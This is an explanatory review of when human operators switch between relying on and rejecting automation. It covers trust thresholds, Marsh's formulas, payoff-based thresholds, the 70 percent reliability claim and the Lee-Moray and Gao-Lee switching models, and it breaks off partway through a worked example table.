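# Trust thresholds in human-autonomy teams: when operators switch between relying on a system and rejecting it

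## What it means for an operator to trust, distrust and switch

People who supervise automated systems repeatedly choose whether to leave a task with the system or take it over. Pilots make this choice with an autopilot, plant operators with an automatic pump, and drivers with a car that steers itself. A trust threshold is the level of trust at which a person starts or stops leaving the task to the system. Such a threshold would explain why people often switch abruptly, because someone whose trust is just above it needs only one more disappointment to drop below it. Researchers disagree about what sets the threshold, and some evidence suggests that many changes of behaviour have little to do with trust.

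In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 serving US Army aviators four jobs to do at once on a desktop simulator: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. The aviators had a joystick in one hand and a mouse in the other, and could use an on-screen panel to hand any of the jobs to automation or take it back. The automation's reliability, the share of cases it handles correctly, was set to about 70 percent in two of the five-minute trials and 90 percent in the other two. A switch is an observed change from relying on the system to working by hand, or the reverse. For example, an aviator who hands over the tracking, sees the target wander and takes the joystick back has switched.

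Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. The machine does the moment-to-moment work, while the person starts it, watches it and steps in when necessary. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes automated machines from autonomous ones by self-governance. Automation carries out a function that a person used to perform, while an autonomous system also learns from new information and permanently changes what it can do. The paper also distinguishes one operator supervising machines from a human-autonomy team, in which people and autonomous agents have distinct roles and depend on each other's work. The classic experiments on switching put one person in charge of an automatic controller, so they don't by themselves show that their findings apply to teams.

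### Attitude and behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust in a way that later researchers have mostly adopted. Trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to a bad one. An operator would have no need to trust automation that could not fail, or whose failure would have no bad consequences.

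Reliance is the behavior of leaving a task to the system or acting on its output. Some researchers use "reliance" only for doing nothing while an alarm stays silent, and call acting on an alarm "compliance". Switching concerns reliance in the broad sense.

Lee and See place an intention between the attitude of trust and the behaviour of relying on the system. Beliefs about the system shape trust, trust helps to form an intention to use the system, and the operator acts on that intention if circumstances allow. An aviator might believe that the automatic tracker errs one time in ten, trust it on the whole, and intend to hand over the tracking, but not do so because a radio call comes in. Self-confidence, the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task manually, also influences the intention. It is a separate attitude from trust, since an aviator can trust the tracker and still have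 more confidence in their own manual tracking.

Relying on a system when one should not is misuse, and rejecting it when one should rely on it is disuse. Lee and See give real examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot in command until it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice for about a day that a faulty navigation system was taking them off course, and the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. A system's error rate does not settle whether someone was wrong to rely on it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that a person may sensibly leave a job to a system that does it worse than they would, if that frees them for something more important.

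Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of the system's capability, so distrust in their sense is always an error, and an operator who expects nothing of a useless system does not distrust it. Elsewhere the word means expecting the system to fail or do harm, whether or not that expectation is fair. Arguments about why people switch concern distrust in this broader sense.

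### How fast trust can move

Researchers commonly divide trust into three layers, according to the review in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023). Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation of any kind. It is influenced by culture and age and barely changes over a working day. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the task, its risks and the operator's mood and self-confidence, so it can change within minutes. Learned trust comes from experience with one system. It can change after a single failure and keep growing over years of use.

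Disposition alone can't explain why an operator takes over three minutes into a trial, because it was the same a minute earlier. It might still influence who takes over. Lee and See describe how a slight difference in initial trust could lead one operator to engage the automation and another to stay with manual control. The first then sees it working and trusts it more, while the second sees little of it and may come to trust it less. By this reasoning, fairly similar people could split into a group that trusts the automation and a group that doesn't. The National Academies committee reports that trust does split into two clusters after highly reliable automation fails, but that predisposition to trust does not explain the split well.

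Trust also lags behind events. Inertia is the tendency of trust or reliance to stay near its earlier value after conditions have changed. Lee and See find this inertia in both directions, with trust taking time to fall after a fault and to recover. Hysteresis means that the response depends on history, so an operator who stops using the automation at one level of trust might not start again until trust has risen well past that level. If so, there are two thresholds, one for stopping and one for resuming use.

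### Measuring trust, and the problem of circularity

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so any claim about a trust threshold depends on a proxy measure. Kohn and colleagues found thirty in use. The most popular published questionnaire is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which Jian and colleagues introduced in 2000. Some of its 12 items concern the system's reliability and integrity, and others concern whether it deceives or is likely to cause harm. Researchers can report trust and distrust separately, or reverse the distrust items and produce a single score, which assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust. Kohn and colleagues relay criticisms that the checklist is less sensitive than some alternatives, that it has a positive bias, and that its trust and distrust items may not measure the same thing.

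For studying switches, timing is probably the bigger problem. Twelve questions take long enough to answer that experimenters usually ask them after a block of work or at the end. A pilot who stops using the automation in minute two of a five-minute block and resumes in minute four gives only one set of answers for the whole block.

Repeated single-item ratings, often given on a slider, measure trust closer to the moment of a switch. A widely copied item from Lee and Moray's 1994 work on a simulated plant reads "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?", and a matching item measures self-confidence. Other experimenters ask only whether trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since the last report. Frequent ratings can show trust changing before a switch, but they interrupt the task, and researchers can't check a single item for internal consistency. People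 may also use the scale differently, so a threshold of 60 out of 100 is meaningful only for the person who gave the ratings.

Behaviour is the easiest thing to record because software can log every handover and takeover without interrupting anyone. Physiological measures such as eye tracking may allow similar recording. But the logs don't show why operators acted as they did. Kohn and colleagues describe inferring those reasons from behaviour as an inverse problem, and they warn that an overloaded or badly trained operator may go on relying on a system they distrust. Averaging also removes the order of decisions, which researchers need to study switching. Four acceptances and one refusal give a "trust rate" of 0.8 whether the refusal came first or last.

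Many studies nevertheless define trust as reliance or compliance, as the National Academies committee observes. This definition makes claims about trust thresholds circular. Suppose an operator relies on a system whenever trust, *T*, is above a threshold, *θ*, and the experimenter infers *T* from whether the operator relies. The experimenter must then conclude that *T* was below *θ* at every takeover and above it at every return to reliance, so no pattern of behaviour could count against the claim.

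Measuring trust, *T*, separately from switching makes the explanation less circular, but the threshold, *θ*, still can't be observed directly. The experimenter has to estimate *θ* from some of a person's switches and use it to predict the others, or tie it to something measurable, such as how serious a mistake would be. If *θ* can be adjusted to fit each new switch, the model can fit any pattern of switching.

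When researchers measure trust and reliance separately, they find the two only loosely connected. Patton gathered published correlations between people's trust ratings and their "dependence" on automation, her term for reliance in the broad sense. The weighted average was .15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in use. Individual results ran from −.23 to .71. The .71 came from an experiment with six participants that also produced a correlation of −.16, so small samples must explain some of that spread. Patton and Wickens (2024) likewise found in the journal version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more.

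This is a strong reason not to infer trust from behaviour, but it is only weak evidence against thresholds, because the correlations compare different people. Suppose one aviator has a threshold of 70 and a current trust of 65, while another has a threshold of 40 and a trust of 45. The first works by hand and the second leaves the automation on. Both follow their thresholds perfectly, yet the more trusting aviator relies less on the automation. Testing whether people have thresholds therefore requires repeated measurements of the same person.

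Ranes and colleagues had each aviator complete the Jian checklist after each of four trials. Neither the checklist nor a questionnaire on general propensity to trust predicted how long the aviators left the automation on (every p value was above .48), and raising the reliability from 70 to 90 percent made no detectable difference either. But reliance did vary by job. Across 68 trials (17 aviators with four each), the aviators handed over resource management without being prompted in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. If each aviator had a single level of trust and a single threshold, they would have handed over all four jobs or none. Perhaps they trusted the automation more for some jobs than for others, which one checklist per trial could not detect, or perhaps trust had little effect on what they handed over. The study was too small to tell,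 with seventeen people working for twenty minutes each.

### Three events behind one switch

An aviator who has left the tracking to the automation may take it back because trust has fallen or because the threshold has risen. In the first case, the target might have wandered twice, so the aviator expects less of the automation and *T* has dropped below an unchanged *θ*. In the second, the automation is as good as before and the aviator believes it is, but a miss now has more serious consequences, so the same trust is no longer enough.

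Neither may have moved, either. The aviator might take over because the other three jobs need little attention, or because an instructor said to. Lee and See give other such reasons, including the effort of engaging the automation, and curiosity, when people knowingly accept worse performance to learn how a system behaves.

An operator may take over from a system because their trust fell, because the level of trust they require rose (as it may when the stakes are higher), or because of something unrelated to trust, such as a change in workload or instructions. The log records the same takeover in all three cases. Trust ratings taken just before the takeover can reveal a fall in trust, but they stay flat in the other two cases. To tell those two apart, the experimenter has to vary the stakes while holding workload and instructions fixed, then vary workload and instructions while holding the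 stakes fixed, and see which change brings on the switch.

An operator can judge how well an automatic controller runs a pump only while the controller is running it. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust does not fully recover when a faulty controller improves. A low trust rating collected after an operator takes over may therefore be partly a result of the takeover.

The same takeover can also be described as falling trust or as a rising threshold, depending on how trust is defined. In the three-layer scheme, risk influences situational trust, so higher stakes can lower trust. Kohn and colleagues borrow a model of trust within organisations, in which people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive. Higher stakes then raise the amount of trust required without changing trust itself. Either definition will do, provided the experimenter chooses one in advance.

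There are four competing accounts of why operators switch between relying on a system and rejecting it. In the first, an operator takes over when trust drops below a threshold set by the risks and stakes of the situation. In the second, the operator switches, after some delay, when trust in the system falls below self-confidence. In the third, trust and distrust are separate states, so an operator can come to distrust a system rather than just have little trust in it. In the fourth, the switch results from workload, effort, rules and other pressures that can change behaviour while trust stays the same.

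## First account: trust crosses a line set by risk and stakes

In the first account, an operator relies on a system when they trust it more than the situation requires. Marsh's *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994) gives formulas for both amounts of trust. He wrote them so that software agents could decide when to cooperate with each other, and he tested them on simulated agents, not people. The formulas make the account precise enough to test, but they are not evidence that operators behave this way.

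### Two formulas and a worked example

Marsh separates general trust in someone from trust in them for a particular job. He would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, but not to fly the plane. He calculates situational trust from general trust:

situational trust = utility × importance × estimated general trust

Utility is what the agent stands to gain, and importance is how much the job matters to the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent estimates general trust from memories of similar situations. A realist averages past experiences, an optimist takes the best and a pessimist takes the worst. If an aviator's experiences with an automatic tracker had values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, a realist would put general trust at 0.7, an optimist at 0.9 and a pessimist at 0.4.

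The other formula gives the level that situational trust must exceed before the agent will cooperate. For an operator, cooperating means leaving the task to the system.

cooperation threshold = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance

Suppose the realist aviator puts utility at 0.9, and both the importance of the tracking and the tracker's competence at 0.8. Situational trust is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. At a risk of 0.4, the threshold is (0.4 ÷ 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.40, so the aviator leaves the tracker on. At a risk of 0.6, the threshold is 0.60, so the aviator takes over. The takeover is abrupt even if the risk grows smoothly. The aviator would leave the tracker on as risk rose from 0.40 to 0.50, but would take over if it rose by another 0.01.

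This threshold formula comes from papers that Marsh published in 1992 and 1993. He goes back to it in a later textbook chapter, eCampusOntario's *And so, to Calculations*. The thesis itself mostly uses a different formula, which adds general trust to competence, because he had come to think that trusting someone should also lower the threshold for cooperating with them. It also has a variant for urgent jobs, in which importance lowers the threshold because somebody has to get the job done. The choice of formula changes what the aviator does:

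| Threshold formula | Threshold at risk 0.4 | Threshold at risk 0.6 | Risk at which the aviator takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| (risk ÷ competence) × importance | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.504 |
| (risk ÷ (competence + general trust)) × importance | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.945 |
| risk ÷ ((competence + general trust) × importance) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.605 |

When trust is 0.504 and risk is 0.6, the aviator takes over only under the original formula. Marsh has doubts about the added trust term. If general trust is negative and exactly offsets competence, the formula divides by zero. If it is even more negative, the threshold falls below zero and keeps falling as risk grows, which he calls nonsensical. He suggests that later work might remove the term, as the textbook chapter does.

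Even the original formula makes it hard to tell a fall in trust from a rise in the threshold. If the tracker loses its target once, the aviator might lower its perceived competence from 0.8 to 0.6. At a risk of 0.4, the threshold then rises from 0.40 to 0.53, and the aviator takes over before general trust has changed. Lee and See would call the same event a loss of trust. An experimenter who uses the formula therefore has to measure perceived competence separately from trust.

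### Untrust

In *Can We See It?*, another chapter of the same textbook, Marsh places distrust and trust on one scale from −1 to +1. Values below zero represent distrust, an active expectation that the other party will behave against one's interests. Zero means there is too little information to judge. Values above the cooperation threshold represent trust in the full sense. In 2005, Marsh and his colleague Mark Dibben named the zone between zero and the threshold "untrust", meaning positive trust that falls short of what the situation requires.

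The aviator who takes over at a risk of 0.6 is in this zone, with trust of 0.504 against a threshold of 0.60. They think fairly well of the tracker but still won't use it. Anyone who inferred distrust from the takeover would be wrong, and might try to persuade the aviator that the tracker is harmless when the aviator never thought it was harmful. A backup that made a miss less serious could lead the aviator to use the tracker again without any change in trust.

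Researchers can't identify untrust from a questionnaire alone, because the upper limit of untrust depends on the situation. The aviator's 0.504 counts as trust at one level of risk and as untrust at another.

Marsh's scale includes complete distrust, at −1, but excludes +1 because, he argues, someone who trusts blindly has stopped considering the other party. In the thesis he also sketched a separate negative threshold for distrust, which would leave a neutral band on both sides of zero, whereas the textbook chapter starts distrust at zero. Both versions put trust and distrust on a single scale, which the third account disputes.

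Multiplying numbers from such a scale can give strange results. An agent with general trust of −0.5, in a situation with a utility of −0.5, has positive situational trust because the product of two negatives is positive. The thesis calls this behaviour Machiavellian. eCampusOntario's chapter avoids this result by assuming that utility and importance are always positive.

### Importance cancels out

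In the original formulas, an operator relies on the system when

utility × importance × general trust > (risk ÷ competence) × importance

Importance multiplies both sides, so it cancels whenever it is above zero. What remains is

utility × general trust × competence > risk

For the aviator, halving the importance from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers situational trust to 0.252. It also lowers the threshold to 0.20 at the lower risk and 0.30 at the higher risk, so both decisions stay the same. Importance also cancels out in the thesis's main formula, and it can affect the decision only in the variant for urgent jobs.

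Capping the values could stop importance from cancelling out, but the cap in eCampusOntario's chapter does not. It lowers any threshold above 1 to exactly 1, and since trust never reaches 1, the agent refuses to cooperate with or without the cap. A lower cap would let importance affect the decision. If a designer capped all thresholds at 0.5, the aviator's trust of 0.504 would be enough to cooperate at a risk of 0.6. Halving the importance would lower trust to 0.252 and the threshold to 0.30, which is below the cap, so trust would no longer be enough.

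When importance is zero, trust and the threshold are both zero. Marsh concludes that the agent will then always cooperate, concedes that this is not necessarily good, and leaves the problem for future work. His rule doesn't quite support that conclusion, since it requires trust to exceed the threshold and here the two are equal.

Whether the cancellation is a flaw depends on what importance means. Marsh says that including importance lets an agent respond when a job that hardly mattered last week becomes vital. The formulas don't achieve this, because importance never changes the decision. But if importance scales everything at stake equally, it should cancel. Making the gains, the losses and the results of manual work all ten times larger doesn't change which option is better. The cancellation is wrong only when a change in the situation affects some stakes more than others, for example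 by making a miss more harmful without making a hit more valuable. These formulas can represent such a change only through risk.

The first account therefore makes the testable prediction that raising the bonus and penalty for the whole task in proportion should not cause switching, but raising only the penalty for the automation's errors should.

### The threshold for a rational operator

Marsh quotes the social scientist Diego Gambetta on why higher stakes should raise the threshold. Gambetta argues that people need more trust when misplacing it could do more harm than withholding it. A soldier who walks about in a trench in view of the enemy needs great trust that the enemy will keep an unspoken truce, because being wrong would be far worse than lying low.

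The soldier is comparing two options, but the cooperation threshold has no separate term for the value of doing the job manually. When risk is zero, the threshold is zero, so any positive situational trust is enough for the operator to rely on the system, even if it does the job much worse than the operator would. The operator could subtract the value of manual work from utility, but the formula doesn't require this.

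Expected value, the average result of a choice over many repetitions, gives a threshold that includes the alternative. Let *r* be the system's reliability, *B* the benefit of a correct action, *C* the cost of a wrong one and *m* the average value of doing the task manually. The system earns *B* in a share *r* of cases and loses *C* in the rest. An operator who cares only about the average result should rely on it when

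*rB* − (1 − *r*)*C* > *m*

Collecting the terms in *r* gives *r*(*B* + *C*) > *m* + *C*, and so

*r* > (*m* + *C*) ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If *B* and *C* are both 100 and manual work is worth 40, the threshold is 140 ÷ 200 = 0.70. If a wrong action instead loses 900 and manual work is worth 80, the threshold is 980 ÷ 1,000 = 0.98. An operator should leave the first task to a system that is right 95 percent of the time, but do the second manually. If manual work is worth as much as a correct action by the system, the threshold reaches 1 and no system is good enough.

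The two examples differ in the value of manual work as well as the loss from an error, so they don't show that high stakes alone justify a high threshold. Suppose that manual errors do as much harm as the system's errors, and that the operator is right in a share *q* of cases. Then *m* = *qB* − (1 − *q*)*C*, and the threshold simplifies to *q*, which doesn't depend on the stakes. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time should rely on any system that is right more often, whether the loss from an error is 100 or 900. On this assumption, the 0.98 threshold in the second example corresponds to an operator who is right 98 percent of the time.

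Stakes matter when a system's error and an operator's error do different amounts of harm, perhaps because someone working manually notices a mistake early enough to limit the damage. They also matter when manual work takes effort. If saving that effort is worth *e*, the threshold becomes *q* − *e* ÷ (*B* + *C*). With *q* at 0.70, *B* at 100 and *e* at 20, the threshold is 0.60 when the harm from an error, *C*, is 100 and 0.68 when it is 900. The more harm an error does, the less sense it makes to rely on an inferior system just to save effort.

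Operators rarely know *r*, so they act on an estimate. The formula does not directly give a trust threshold, because Lee and See define trust as an attitude rather than as this estimate. A trust rating of 70 out of 100 does not necessarily mean that the operator expects the system to be right 70% of the time. Operators also have to estimate *q*, so it is natural to compare trust with self-confidence, as the second account does.

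### Is 70 percent reliability a general threshold?

By this reasoning, no single reliability threshold could be right for every task, yet researchers often cite a figure of about 70 percent. In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) brought together earlier experiments on aids that tell people whether something, such as a fault or a target, is present. They concluded that an aid needs to be about 70 percent reliable to improve performance.

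That break-even point is for performance and doesn't show when people stop trusting or using an aid. They may follow an aid that makes them worse or ignore one that would help. It is also an average over particular tasks. An aid that is right 75 percent of the time has little to offer people who are right 95 percent of the time on their own, but one that is right 60 percent of the time could be useful on a task they can barely do.

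Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, in *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, linked the figure to trust itself. In their laboratory task, 30 people, most of them university students, played quality inspectors in a factory that made drinking glasses. A warning light came on when an automatic monitor judged a glass faulty. Participants chose whether to pass or examine each glass without seeing it, using only the light. They then learned whether they had been right, and won or lost a fictitious $100. After every trial they estimated the monitor's accuracy and their own, and rated their trust from 1 to 7.

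Everyone began with ten practice trials on a perfect monitor. They then did 30 trials with each of seven monitors, in random order, whose accuracies ranged from 30 to 90 percent in steps of ten. After one trial, people trusted all seven about equally. By the fifth trial, their ratings had separated in line with the monitors' accuracy, and by the twenty-fifth, the ratings had settled. Trust grew in monitors that were more than 70 percent accurate and fell in those below 70 percent. Yu and colleagues concluded that 70 percent accuracy is the threshold that determines whether people will trust and use a system.

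The ratings may have a simpler explanation. Yu and colleagues also report that trust started at various levels and moved towards the monitor's actual accuracy. If people generally start with fairly high trust, perhaps because they have just used a perfect monitor, their trust will rise for the best monitors and fall for the others. The dividing line would then show where trust started, and it might have been at 50 percent if people had expected less at first.

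Their data on reliance show no clear change at 70 percent either. Yu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the relation between perceived accuracy and how often people followed the light. The line predicts that people follow a monitor 80 percent of the time if they think it is 60 percent accurate, 85 percent of the time at 70 and 90 percent of the time at 80. In the last five trials with each monitor, the observed rates were:

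| Perceived accuracy of the monitor | Share of decisions that followed the light |
|---|---|
| 41–50% | 56% |
| 51–60% | 75% |
| 61–70% | 77% |
| 71–80% | 79% |
| 81–90% | 94% |
| 91–100% | 98% |

The largest increases come just above 50 percent and just above 80 percent, with almost no increase at 70 percent. These are group averages, so they can't rule out individual thresholds. If each person had a sharp threshold but at a different level, the average would still rise gradually. Yu and colleagues say that individuals showed a similar rising trend, but that could mean either a gradual rise or a sudden one.

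The increase just above 50 percent matches the payoffs. A correct decision earned $100 and a wrong one cost $100, and someone who ignored the light could only guess. If good and faulty glasses were equally common, guessing earned nothing on average, and the threshold was (0 + 100) ÷ (100 + 100) = 0.50. Below that, people should have done the opposite of what the light indicated, since a monitor that is wrong 70 percent of the time is quite informative. But even when they thought a monitor was right at most 10 percent of the time, they followed it in 45 percent of their last decisions. No real money was involved, so they had little reason to work out the best strategy.

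Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor was among the simplest possible decision aids, that their findings are mainly correlational, and that they did not examine runs of successes or failures, which could matter a good deal. People who start with an aid that is right only half the time can keep losing trust in it as it improves past 70 percent to 100 percent, at least when nobody tells them whether its answers were correct, whereas people who start with the aid at 70 percent can gain trust as it improves. A threshold that depended only on current reliability would not account for this difference.

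People also don't seem to apply one figure to every job, since Ranes and colleagues' aviators handed over some jobs far more often than others. The 70 percent figure may still be a reasonable warning to designers that an aid below it often won't help, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that people in general switch at that point.

### The critical trust level

*The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023) applies the border between trust and untrust to users of automated homes. It defines a critical trust level as a point or interval beyond which people refuse the automation, and explains why that level might depend on how much freedom the automation has. Suppose a smart home wrongly concludes that its owner wants cheeseburgers for a business lunch. If it only suggests a menu, the owner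 loses a few seconds. If it orders ten cheeseburgers without telling anyone, it could ruin the meeting. The mistake is the same, but the cost of a wrong action, *C*, is much higher in the second case.

In their online simulation, participants moved around a virtual living room and carried out simple tasks, such as switching on a light, which the house sometimes switched off again to save energy. The 16 conditions combined four levels of automation, low or high frequency of automated responses, and low or high conflict between participant and house. Halvachi and colleagues received 324 responses but, after removing unreliable ones, analyzed 128, an average of eight people per condition. More conflict reduced the average trust score from 6.30 to 5.70 and average acceptance from 4.24 to 3.76.

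Halvachi and colleagues never estimate a critical level of trust. They measured acceptance with a questionnaire, which included whether participants would buy the home, rather than by giving them a choice between using the house and refusing it. They cite earlier correlations between trust and acceptance as grounds for dividing people into "users" and "refusers", but a correlation would appear just as readily if acceptance rose steadily with trust and no such groups existed.

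Their correlation between trust and acceptance was 0.57, far above the average of 0.15 that Patton found between trust and use. Part of the difference may be because the acceptance score included whether the home "can be counted on" and whether it was a competent performer, which many people would call questions about trust. Each person gave only one set of ratings, after two short scenarios, so the data can't show anyone crossing from acceptance to refusal.

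### Trust as reduced monitoring

In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) place the threshold elsewhere. They define trust as checking less often on what someone does. Their study is a mathematical model with no human participants. Pairs of simulated agents play a game repeatedly, and in each round each agent either cooperates or defects, which means taking advantage of its partner. Checking what the partner did lowers an agent's payoff. Agents tend to copy strategies with higher payoffs, so those strategies spread.

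A trusting agent begins by checking its partner every round and copying the partner's last move. It counts the partner's cooperative moves minus defections. Once the count reaches a threshold, *θ*, the agent cooperates without waiting to see the partner's moves and checks only occasionally, with probability *p* in each round. If a check reveals a defection, the agent goes back to checking every round for the rest of the game.

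This can save a lot of effort. Over 50 rounds with a partner that always cooperates, an agent with *θ* = 5 and *p* = 0.1 checks five times at the start and about 4.5 times after that, instead of 50 times. But if the partner starts to defect as soon as the checks become rare, it will take ten rounds on average for a check to catch it. Perret and colleagues include a strategy that cooperates until it has won the other agent's trust and then defects.

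Trusting strategies nevertheless evolved across a wide range of games. They increased cooperation most where the temptation to defect was strong, and they also helped when agents sometimes defected by accident. Two agents that check every round and copy each other's moves start retaliating after the first accident, whereas a trusting agent often misses it and keeps cooperating.

Applied to operators, the model separates trust from reliance. A pilot who leaves the autopilot on but checks every instrument is relying on it without trusting it in the model's sense. Marsh similarly places "trust, but verify" below the cooperation threshold. However, his agents do not cooperate below that threshold, while those of Perret and colleagues can cooperate under full monitoring. Operators could therefore make two separate switches, one from close watching to occasional checks and another from automatic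 to manual control. A log of takeovers records only the switch to manual control, but eye tracking might reveal the change in checking.

The model also produces hysteresis without including an attitude that changes slowly. An agent needs several good rounds before it relaxes, and a single observed defection permanently ends the relaxed phase. But *θ* and *p* are fixed within each strategy, so an agent doesn't become more careful when a defection would be especially harmful. To fit the first account, both would have to vary with the stakes, so that in a dangerous situation an operator would want a longer record of good performance before relaxing and would check more often afterwards.

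## Second account: trust is weighed against self-confidence, with a delay

In the second account, operators leave a system on while their trust in it is clearly higher than their self-confidence, and take over once their self-confidence is clearly higher, so they switch some time after the balance has changed. Lee and Moray suggested this comparison in 1992 after studying how people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Much of the evidence for it comes from laboratory tasks that use versions of that plant. Raeth and Reising (1998), in _Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation_, describe the participants in the original experiments as inexperienced.

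### How trust moved in the plant

The plant had two pumps and a heater, and participants could set each to automatic or manual control. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after both faults.

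Lee and Moray then fitted an equation that predicts trust on each trial from current events and those of the trial before. With the coefficients multiplied out, the version that Raeth and Reising give is:

trust now = 0.57 × last trust − 0.74 × fault now + 0.296 × last fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × last performance

Performance is a percentage of the best possible result, and the fault term is the fault's size, from 1 to 4. A faulty pump delivered more or less than its setting, by an average of 15 percent at size 1 and 35 percent at size 4.

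If a fault of size 4 lasts for one trial and performance holds up, trust immediately drops by 0.74 × 4 = 2.96 points. It is still 0.50 points below its original level one trial later, and 0.29 below a trial after that. If the fault continues, trust is 3.46 points below its original level in the second trial and 3.75 below in the third, and it levels out at 4.13 below. The inertia is mild, because about 72 percent of the eventual drop comes in the first trial. Faults can also hurt performance, and a ten-point loss of performance immediately lowers trust by another 0.62 points.

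The equation treats falls and recoveries in trust alike. In the first trial after a lasting fault is repaired, trust regains 2.96 points, the same amount it lost when the fault began. But *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) points out that trust in the plant experiment did not fully recover when the pump improved. The equation would explain that only if performance stayed low.

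Including events from further back did not improve the fit. Moray told Raeth and Reising that people in this experiment therefore seemed to use only the previous trial. Older faults can still matter because their effects remain in the level of trust from the previous trial.

Raeth and Reising thought that pilots would remember more than the single earlier trial, so they replaced it with a weighted average of many earlier moments. They then used the equation to simulate a three-hour combat mission with seven faults, without real pilots. The simulated "experienced" pilot, who gave older moments more weight, lost less trust than the "inexperienced" one, reaching a low of 19 percent instead of 14. But the experienced pilot also took about 17 minutes longer to get back to 90 percent, because in this model a long memory keeps trust low after a run of bad moments.

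### Trust minus self-confidence

An operator deciding whether to rely on a system needs to consider self-confidence as well as trust. Someone who rates their trust in an automatic pump at 4 out of 10 has good reason to leave it on if they rate their confidence in controlling the pump themselves at 2. The payoff-based threshold in the first account rests on a similar comparison.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four laboratory experiments on the plant. In the second, a statistical model combined people's trust and self-confidence with their individual biases for or against automation. It accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in how they used the three automatic controllers. The same model also described people's behaviour in the third experiment, which used different faults. The biases matched people's general attitudes towards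 automation, so they were probably not just statistical error.

According to Gao and Lee's summary, Lee and Moray (1994) found that people's use of automatic control depended on the difference between their trust and self-confidence, how much they had used automatic control before, and individual bias. People seldom used the automation for only part of a trial. They tended to use it throughout when their trust was higher than their self-confidence, and not at all when their self-confidence was higher.

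I would not be surprising if a model with these ingredients fitted well even when the comparison did little of the work.

If someone always prefers manual control, their choices are easy to predict without asking about trust, and people may also repeat an earlier choice out of habit. The high percentages therefore support the model as a whole, but are weaker evidence for the effect of trust and self-confidence on their own.

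Subtracting one rating from the other also assumes that a point of trust equals a point of self-confidence. Two equally skilled people might rate their own skill at 5 and 8 because one is more modest. A personal bias term can correct for this difference, but the experimenter has to estimate that term from the person's choices, which brings back some of the circularity that separate trust ratings were meant to remove.

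Trust and self-confidence are also not fully independent. In a laboratory task run by Yang and colleagues, 75 adults picked out a picture they had seen before, received advice from an automated aid and then chose again. Correct advice raised trust more when the person's first choice had been wrong. Wrong advice lowered trust slightly more when the first choice had been right, but this effect was marginal. Trust in the aid thus already included some comparison with the person's own performance, so subtracting self-confidence from it might count that performance twice.

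*Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, a Purdue master's thesis, models trust and self-confidence as linked hidden states, using data from 340 participants. In the model, decisions to rely on the system vary with the combination of the two, not simply with the difference between them. However, the model infers those states partly from behaviour, so it can't independently test whether they cause that behaviour.

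The link between trust and task allocation may not be unique to automation. *The dynamics of trust* compared automation with human partners in two simulated process-control experiments. It found the same kind of relationship between trust and handing over tasks for both, though the relationship was weaker for human partners.

### Gao and Lee's model

The 2006 model turns the comparison into a rule for switching. Gao and Lee built it on decision field theory, in which a person's preference between two options builds up over time until it crosses a threshold. The original theory covers single decisions, and they extended it to a series in which each choice affects what the operator sees next.

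The model starts with capability, meaning how well automatic and manual control can each run the plant at that moment. A fault lowers one of the two capabilities. The operator doesn't know either value, but holds a belief about each. When the operator can observe a form of control, the belief moves towards its true capability:

new belief = old belief + (capability − old belief) ÷ *b*₁

The number *b*₁ represents how poorly the display conveys what is happening. At 1, the belief catches up in a single step. At 10, it closes only a tenth of the gap. When the operator can't observe that form of control, the belief drifts back towards its initial value:

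new belief = old belief + (initial belief − old belief) ÷ *b*₀

Beliefs then feed into attitudes. Trust, *T*, is a blend of its previous value and the current belief about the automation:

*T* = (1 − *s*) × previous *T* + *s* × belief about automation + noise

Self-confidence, *SC*, follows the same rule but uses the belief about manual control. The inertia rate, *s*, runs from 0 to 1, and a lower value means more inertia. The noise represents everything else that makes attitudes fluctuate.

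Preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence, *P* = *T* − *SC*. An operator in automatic control switches to manual when *P* falls below −*θ*, and switches back when *P* rises above +*θ*. Between those two values, operators stay in their current mode.

### A worked example

Suppose manual control has a capability of 0.6, and the automation has a capability of 0.9 when it works and 0 during a fault. The capability difference is then +0.3 in normal running and −0.6 during the fault. The operator's beliefs are accurate, there is no noise, *s* is 0.5 and *θ* is 0.27. At each step, the new *P* is halfway between the old *P* and the capability difference.

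| Step | Automation | Capability difference | *P* | Control chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Working | +0.3 | 0.30 | Automatic |
| 1 | Faulty | −0.6 | −0.15 | Automatic |
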